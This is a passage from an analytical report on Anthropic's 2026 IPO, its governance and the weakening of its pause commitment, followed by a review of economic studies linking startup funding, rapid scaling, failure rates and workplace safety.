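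Amazon had separately invested $8 billion by the end of 2024. In the IPO, Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Even before the banks bought the extra shares they had an option on, the $81.3 billion offering was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies, most of them suppliers, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock.

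The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion. The shares fell to $88.91 the next day, and Nolan reported that by 28 November the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the shares would be worth about a third less than the offer price.

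Shareholders at most listed companies could respond to such a fall by voting against the directors, but Anthropic's can only sell. That protects the founders from being dismissed for a costly delay, but it doesn't protect their wealth or their employees'. Each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $23 billion at the first day's close, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

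### What Amazon and Google have instead of votes

After the flotation, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, not counting the banks' extra shares. Neither can vote on general matters. If either sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares usually become ordinary voting shares, but the founders still keep 50.1%.

Their contracts matter more. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and agreed to supply up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity, according to a funding announcement republished by the Singaporean investor GIC. Google and the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to supply another five gigawatts. Google had also promised $20 billion of further financing if Anthropic met certain conditions. It bought $10 billion of stock at the flotation, which left $10 billion still available. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw such financing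 and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but he found no evidence that a supplier had used these rights to pressure the company.

Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the total equals more than 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic needs to keep growing very fast whatever its shareholders want.

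Anthropic is not short of cash for now. Mowshowitz put its cash in hand before the flotation at $131 billion, and the company expected to keep another $117 billion from the flotation itself. Together, these sums would cover the next year's commitments about three and a half times, so Anthropic could afford to delay a model for some months. A delay of several years would be much harder, because suppliers would still expect payment for capacity that Anthropic had ordered expecting rapid growth.

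### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures it would need before building more dangerous models. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the required procedures. This commitment applied whether or not Anthropic was ahead of its competitors.

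The promise had exceptions from the start. The first version allowed one for extreme emergencies, and from 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Otherwise, the rule was that Anthropic would stop if it wasn't ready.

Under the February 2026 revision, according to TIME magazine, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It would no longer be bound to stop if it was behind or level with a rival. In exchange, it promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

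Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also said that some of the strongest safeguards in the old policy might be impossible without government help, and that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold.

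Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME he could understand the change but read it as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with the technology. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment causing alarm. Mowshowitz was harsher about the S-1 eight months later. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

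Kaplan's argument is strongest if the other developers would carry on. Nobody can easily check that, because each company can give the same reason for continuing. A promise to pause is also most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and the new wording removes the obligation when it would hurt most, with a rival close behind.

### Investors or competitors?

No document or witness has shown that investors asked for the new policy, though the timing gives some reason to suspect that they did. Anthropic announced its $30 billion round on 12 February 2026, and the policy followed 12 days later. But the money was already committed by then, so Anthropic could not have needed the revision to secure it unless investors had learned of the plan in advance.

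Competition explains the new wording better than shareholder pressure does, because the duty to delay now depends on Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. A shareholder demand for higher profits would not obviously lead to that condition. The later S-1 also supports this explanation. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic treated using AI to build better AI as central to its business in the filing, and claimed that it would lose to its rivals without it.

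Pressure from investors and pressure from rivals are hard to separate completely. Losing to a rival would matter less if Anthropic had not promised to spend $900 billion, and it could make such promises only because investors had given it so much money. But Anthropic's defences protect it only from investors. If it paused for a year, no investor could vote out the chief executive, but customers could switch to OpenAI or Google the same day.

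### Those who stayed and those who left

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 staff. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Their complaint is about growth, which the funding paid for, and is closer to what Uber admitted in its prospectus than to the overruled warnings that former Cruise employees described.

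Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. On the day of the flotation, he spoke outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction.

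After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his own estimate of the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. He and Coxon therefore seem to disagree less about the size of the danger than about whether working at Anthropic reduces it. Hubinger's statement is evidence that a senior employee can publicly say the company works in an extremely dangerous field and keep his job, but not that he could stop a model from being released.

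On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies. If many of them did, the public would notice, as it noticed Coxon. But Anthropic's directors and trustees rely on staff to tell them what is going wrong, and they would have fewer safety-minded staff to ask.

A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wanted to prove that careful development and commercial success can go together, and to get AI companies competing over safety. This argument can hold where customers value safety, as when a bank picks the model least likely to leak its data. It is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because a customer gains little from choosing the company that would have paused. Anthropic gave much the same reason for revising its policy, arguing that other companies would not follow if it stopped.

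Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to cause a fatal disaster. Adler was relaying other people's opinions and has not worked at Anthropic, but his account suggests that the company's reputation among its former allies has suffered.

### Has the trust ever opposed anyone?

The trust is not publicly known to have blocked a decision, removed a director or criticised Anthropic's managers. It had an obvious occasion to object when Anthropic revised its scaling policy. The policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, and no trustee is known to have objected. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so at most three trust-appointed directors were in office.

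The trustees may have agreed with the change, or argued against it in private and lost. They may also have won concessions that were not made public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported days before the S-1 that the trust operated under undisclosed rules. The trust can demand notice before certain major steps, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but there would be no public record of a warning given in a private meeting.

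The trust also has less direct power than its reputation suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the S-1, trustees advise and choose directors but have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release, though it is not known to have used it.

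Investors have put in well over $100 billion without gaining control of the board, so the design has achieved its clearest purpose. Whether the trust can restrain the founders is unknown, because no public disagreement has tested it. The flotation makes such a disagreement slightly easier to detect. A listed company must normally report a director's departure within four business days, and must say so if the director resigned over a disagreement about how the company is run. If the trustees removed a director, outsiders would now learn of it, though perhaps not the reason.

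## What statistical studies show about funding, growth and failure

Cases such as Uber, Cruise and Builder.ai help explain particular failures, but they can't show whether companies that raise more money fail more often. Economists have studied this by comparing thousands of startups, most of them little known.

Statistical studies have found that startups fail more often if they expand very early, or if they first raise money when investors are unusually active. There is little evidence that a larger round itself makes a company more likely to fail. Most of this research measures failure by bankruptcies and closures, though, so it doesn't count companies that stay in business for decades while their products hurt people.

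### Expanding before the product is ready

Early scaling means hiring managers and sales staff before a startup has tested whether its product works and sells. Companies don't announce when they begin to scale, so Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, dated the start of scaling from a startup's first job advertisement for a manager or salesperson. They analysed 6.3 million job postings by more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010.

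The average startup began scaling after four years. Startups that began within six to 12 months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication. For example, if 30% of other startups failed, 36% to 42% of those that scaled early would.

Lee and Kim found no evidence that startups that scaled early were more likely to go public or be acquired, although the usual argument for hurrying is that a slow startup gives competitors time to copy it. The link between early scaling and failure was especially strong for platform companies, which connect two groups of users, as Uber connects drivers and passengers. Advocates of fast growth usually cite such companies as their best examples. The Strategic Management Society noted that startups with no competitors when they entered a market tended to scale later than others,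 although fear of imitation should have made them hurry.

Early scalers were also less likely to run A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019) point out in *Experimentation and Startup Performance* that A/B testing has made it far cheaper to try out business ideas, so cost is unlikely to be the reason. Lee and Kim think early scalers commit to an idea before they have learned enough about it. A company that has hired 20 people to sell one version of its product will find it expensive to change that version.

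This explanation is plausible, but Lee and Kim found only an association. Founders who skip tests may be careless in other ways that also lead to failure. A startup might also advertise for salespeople early because its product is selling badly. And a self-driving company can't safely A/B test braking rules around pedestrians, so it has to compare them in simulators and on test tracks, which is slow.

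Lee had run a technology startup while in college. His investors told him to move fast, outpace competitors and avoid bureaucracy, and he told Knowledge at Wharton that following this advice led to the company's failure. Like Parker Conrad's story about Zenefits, this is a founder's account of investors asking for speed.

An older claim about early scaling has weaker support. Gauthier (2011), in *Premature Scaling*, called early scaling the primary cause of failure among more than 3,200 technology startups and classified 70% of them as having scaled prematurely. Hindsight makes it easy to decide that a failed company grew too soon, and Lee and Kim's use of a job advertisement reduces this problem.

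Early scaling is also different from raising a lot of money. A startup with $2 million can scale early by advertising for a salesperson in its sixth month. Waymo has raised billions but was slow to open its service to the public. An AI laboratory that spent $1 billion on computing in its first year would count as a late scaler in Lee and Kim's data if it had not yet advertised for managers or sales staff. A large round makes early scaling easier to afford, but their results don't show how often it leads to early scaling.

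### When risky projects attract the most money

Investors choose which companies to fund, which can create what statisticians call a selection effect. If they give more money to riskier projects, funding and failure will rise together even if the money does no harm. Even a complete list of funding rounds and bankruptcies could therefore be misleading about whether funding causes failure.

Suppose there are 100 routine startups, each with a 20% chance of failing, and 100 experimental ones, each with a 50% chance. Money makes no difference to these chances. Experimental projects need more equipment, so investors give large rounds to 80 of them and to only 20 of the routine ones. The expected failures are:

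| Type of startup | With a large round | With a small round |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Experimental | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 44 of 100 (44%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The rows above the bottom one show that large rounds have no effect on the risk of failure, but someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that they raise it by more than two-thirds. Large rounds could look harmful in the bottom row even if they helped. If a large round cut every startup's risk by a fifth, about 35% of the startups with large rounds would fail, which is still more than the 26% of those with small rounds.

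Selection can also make funding seem more effective than it is, because investors look for startups that they expect to grow, and some of those would have done well anyway. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a working paper that covers virtually all registered American businesses, reports that the choices founders make at the start that predict venture funding also strongly predict a sale or stock market listing without such funding. Ando (2025), in *Dynamics of High-Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists*, likewise models companies as differing in growth potential from the start.

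Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing startups of the same age in the same industry. But investors also see things that no database records, such as how convincing a prototype was. A better method is to find a change in the supply of money that was unrelated to the startups.

### What happens when investors are busy

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, used this method. They studied 12,285 American startups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and checked what had become of them by the end of 2010. They then compared quarters in which many startups received their first funding with quarters in which few did:

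| | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Average first funding | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Startups that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Startups that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing, before new money | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding* | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent* | 8.4 | 5.5 |

*Among startups that later went public.

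Nearly a third of the startups funded in active quarters failed, a much higher share than in less active quarters, but the successful ones were worth more. Multiplying the share that went public by their average value gives about $38 million per startup funded in an active quarter, compared with $26 million in a less active one. This rough calculation leaves out acquisitions and the cost of the investments, but it shows why an investor with many companies might prefer startups from active quarters.

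The difference in failure rates remained when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf controlled for industry, location, the startup's age and the size of its first round. They estimated that the chance of failure was 20% in a fairly quiet quarter and 35% in a fairly busy one.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors back riskier projects in busy periods, not just worse ones, because carelessness alone should have led to more failures but not larger successes. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that the usual projects still get funded in such periods, and "new, more radical things get money as well". The pattern was clearest among experienced investors. Less experienced investors also had more failures in busy periods, but their successes were not clearly larger.

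To test whether the money itself changed investors' choices, the two economists looked at fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments often set one budget for private equity as a whole, so venture funds tend to receive more money when buyout funds do. But how much buyout funds raised one to two years earlier should have little to do with how risky the latest startup ideas are. When buyout funds had raised more, venture investors funded more startups, and those startups again failed more often but had larger successes. The estimated effects were bigger than in the simpler comparison.

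Another possible explanation is that startups that raise money in a boom may need their next round during a slump. If only the strongest can get it, more will fail and the survivors will be unusually valuable, even if investors never chose riskier projects. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that startups first funded in busy periods were younger at the time, which suggests that they differed from the start, but the slump could still explain part of the result.

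Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's results fit Broughman and Wansley's view that venture investors like risk. But investors who choose risky companies don't necessarily push cautious founders to gamble. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf acknowledge that busy markets might also lead investors and founders to manage startups in riskier ways, and bankruptcy records can't separate this effect from the choice of riskier companies.

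### Do larger rounds help companies survive?

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also estimated that, among otherwise similar startups, doubling the size of the first round was associated with a drop of roughly two percentage points in the chance of failure. Startups funded in busy quarters could therefore raise more and fail more often, even though those with larger rounds failed less often than others funded at the same time.

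This is the most direct evidence here on the amount raised, and it counts against the critics' view, but it has two large weaknesses. First, investors may simply have given more to the startups they thought most likely to survive, and the economists did not use buyout fundraising to test that. Second, the average first round in their sample was only $5.5 million, and a company that raises $5 billion may face pressures that no startup in the sample did.

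Puri and Zarutskie (2012), in *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms*, used 25 years of data to compare venture-backed companies with companies that had no venture funding. The venture-backed companies had lower cumulative failure rates, mostly because fewer failed in the first years after receiving the money. They also grew larger, but were no more profitable than matched companies when they closed, were acquired or went public.

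The timing fits the defenders' argument that cash gives companies more time. It also fits selection, because investors try to avoid companies that are about to fail. The study compares companies with and without venture capital, so it can't show whether raising $1 billion is safer than raising $100 million.

Money can raise a company's price as well as its chance of survival. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner (2000) found in *Money chasing deals?* that when investors put more into venture funds, the funds paid higher valuations for new investments, especially in the states with the most venture activity. This held after they allowed for the companies' characteristics and stock market prices, and when they used inflows to buyout funds as a test, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf later did. A startup that raises money in a boom may therefore have a higher valuation to beat next time, in addition to the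 overstatement that Gornall and Strebulaev measured. Gompers and Lerner did not study what managers did to justify the higher valuations.

In *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf review later research on such cycles. They stress that booms and busts can change which companies investors fund, and on what terms, even if the opportunities stay the same.

### Why the AI boom is hard to judge

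Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured activity by the number of startups that received their first funding. The present boom looks different because much of the money goes to a few companies. Walker's (2026) analysis for Carta, *More money, fewer startups*, reports that investment in early-stage companies rose 57% from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, while the number of rounds rose only 2%. This would hardly count as a boom by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's measure. Findings about investors who fund many extra experiments may not apply to investors who put far more money into each company.

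It is also too early to count most of the failures. Walker (2025), in *Once You Take VC Money You Are Building for Many Years*, estimates that a startup that sells shares at a set price will probably operate for at least five to ten years, whether or not it succeeds. An AI company that raised $2 billion in 2025 could still be paying its staff in 2030 even with a hopeless product. Comparing bankruptcies now would make the newest and richest companies look safe because they have not had time to run out of money.

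Some analysts use a quicker measure, the share of startups that raise another round within two years. Carta's *Seed Series A and B Startups Fail at Similar Rates* shows only slightly better results for Series B companies (the third main funding stage) than for seed companies (the first), although later rounds are usually larger. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the companies. It also counts a profitable startup that needs no more money the same as one that has collapsed.

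### Jobs in a boom

Employees bear part of the risk. *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2025) matched 39,000 venture-backed American startups with the online career histories of more than 700,000 college-educated workers from 2003 to 2018. The study treated each industry in each city, such as robotics in Pittsburgh, as a separate market. When venture investment in a market doubled, startup employment there rose by 39% and departures from startups rose by 44%.

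Strong local startups might have attracted the money. Bai therefore predicted each market's funding from how much its investors were investing elsewhere. If a firm that had made many of the robotics investments in Pittsburgh began investing more in the rest of the country, she expected Pittsburgh robotics to get more money too. An increase predicted this way probably had little to do with how good Pittsburgh's startups were.

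Doubling local funding raised a new employee's chance of leaving within two years by 3.5 percentage points, from an average of about 41%. Acquisitions and stock market listings did not explain the extra departures. Startups first funded in hot markets were also more likely to fail. Engineers and other technical workers advanced more slowly afterwards, falling behind over five years by the equivalent of about nine months of a typical career. Business staff lost much less, probably because their skills were easier to use elsewhere.

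High turnover could weaken safety work, because engineers who leave may be the ones who know why a rule exists and which tests once failed. Bai did not measure this effect. Her sample also leaves out workers without a degree or an online profile, which probably includes many vehicle operators. She measured money entering a local market, not the amount any one employer had raised.

### Fast hiring and employee ratings

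Bort, Wiklund and Yu (2025), in *Firm growth and the job satisfaction of the startup workforce*, analyzed 7,962 reviews of 263 American startups from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously. For each review, they averaged the ratings for pay, career opportunities, management, culture and work-life balance. They then compared each company's scores across years when it grew at different rates.

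Employee satisfaction rose with headcount growth up to about 138% a year and then fell, though the true peak could plausibly lie anywhere between 100% and 175%. Headcount growth of 275% instead of 135% lowered the average rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Sales growth had no direct effect on satisfaction, but employees at companies with very rapid sales growth complained more about poor management.

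The decline may be partly because people need time to learn to work together. Doubling a team from ten people to 20 increases the number of possible pairs of colleagues from 45 to 190. New managers also need experience at the company before they can train others, so hiring more of them doesn't immediately solve the problem.

The effect is small, and the peak comes at a higher growth rate than critics of rapid growth might expect. Uber's headcount grew by an average of about 128% a year from the end of 2012 to the end of 2018, slightly below the peak. Judged by the ratings, its average pace would therefore not have stood out as harmful, although Uber admitted that growth had strained its controls.

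Average employee satisfaction is a poor measure of safety culture. Most engineers can enjoy their jobs while human resources ignores repeated complaints about one manager, and a demanding safety review may make a workplace less pleasant. Employees who write reviews of their employer may also differ from those who don't. The work-life rating measures how employees feel about their schedules, not how many hours they work.

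### Targets, owners and injuries

Researchers have measured physical harm more directly at older companies. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared analysts' profit forecasts with workplace injury records for 868 listed American companies between 2002 and 2011. A listed company's share price can fall sharply if its profits miss the forecast even slightly.

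Companies that met or only just beat their forecasts had injury rates roughly 12% higher than other companies, according to the researchers' summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). The extra injuries were associated with higher output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending, which might include training and supervision. The gap in injury rates was smaller in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with many government contracts.

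Critics think something similar happens before a funding round, with a valuation or milestone as the target instead of a profit forecast. But Caskey and Ozel did not observe managers telling anyone to take risks. A surge in customer orders could also have raised profits just enough to meet the forecast while exhausting the staff.

The other comparison seems to give the opposite result. In a private equity buyout, an investment firm buys an entire company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examined buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. The study matched 244 of these companies to 13,452 workplaces and compared changes in their injury rates with changes at similar workplaces that had not changed owners.

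Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% after the buyouts. At a site with 1,000 workers, that would mean about 57 to 59 injuries a year instead of 67. The improvement began in the second year and lasted through at least the fourth. Inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the companies probably weren't just reporting fewer injuries. Injury rates fell less after buyouts that used more debt, although that estimate is less precise.

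The two findings are compatible, because a company that has been bought out no longer has a quarterly forecast to meet. Cohn and colleagues found that safety improved more at companies that had shown signs of short-term pressure, such as close attention from analysts. Executives told them that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. Together, the studies suggest that work can become more dangerous under a deadline and safer under an owner with time and good information.

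*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, however, reports that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts may therefore improve safety by asking questions, even though the targets they set may worsen it. Neither effect applies to private startups, although their investors can also set targets.

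A study of coal mines gives some support to the case for private ownership. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry found that mine safety deteriorated dramatically under listed companies, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. This may be partly because private owners had ties to the local community. A fund with a small stake in a robotics company is unlikely to have such ties to the people its robots could injure.

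Very large venture rounds also differ from buyouts in how much control investors get. A buyout firm controls the company it buys, while the investors in Figure's $1 billion round shared a very small stake. If control and better information explain the fall in injuries after buyouts, investors who accept few rights should not expect the same result. Even formal power may not be enough, since Cohn and colleagues found no link between the fall in injuries and visible changes such as a new board chair or extra directors.

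### Comparing safety with funding

None of these researchers measured safety incidents per dollar raised, or tested whether engineers delay fewer launches after a very large round. Their injury data cover employees, not pedestrians or customers. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show how funding affects safety, because it comes from a comparison with human drivers, not with companies that have raised different amounts.

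Incidents per dollar raised would be a misleading measure. Argo AI would score well, mainly because it raised billions and closed after only a few months of driverless testing. It would be more useful to compare incidents per mile driven, or per hour a robot worked, before and after each funding round at many companies. Researchers would also have to allow for new cities and harder tasks, because companies often raise money to take these on.

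Most of the necessary records are private, and they may not be comparable. One company might log every near miss while another has no system for recording them, as Robert Gruendel alleges of Figure.
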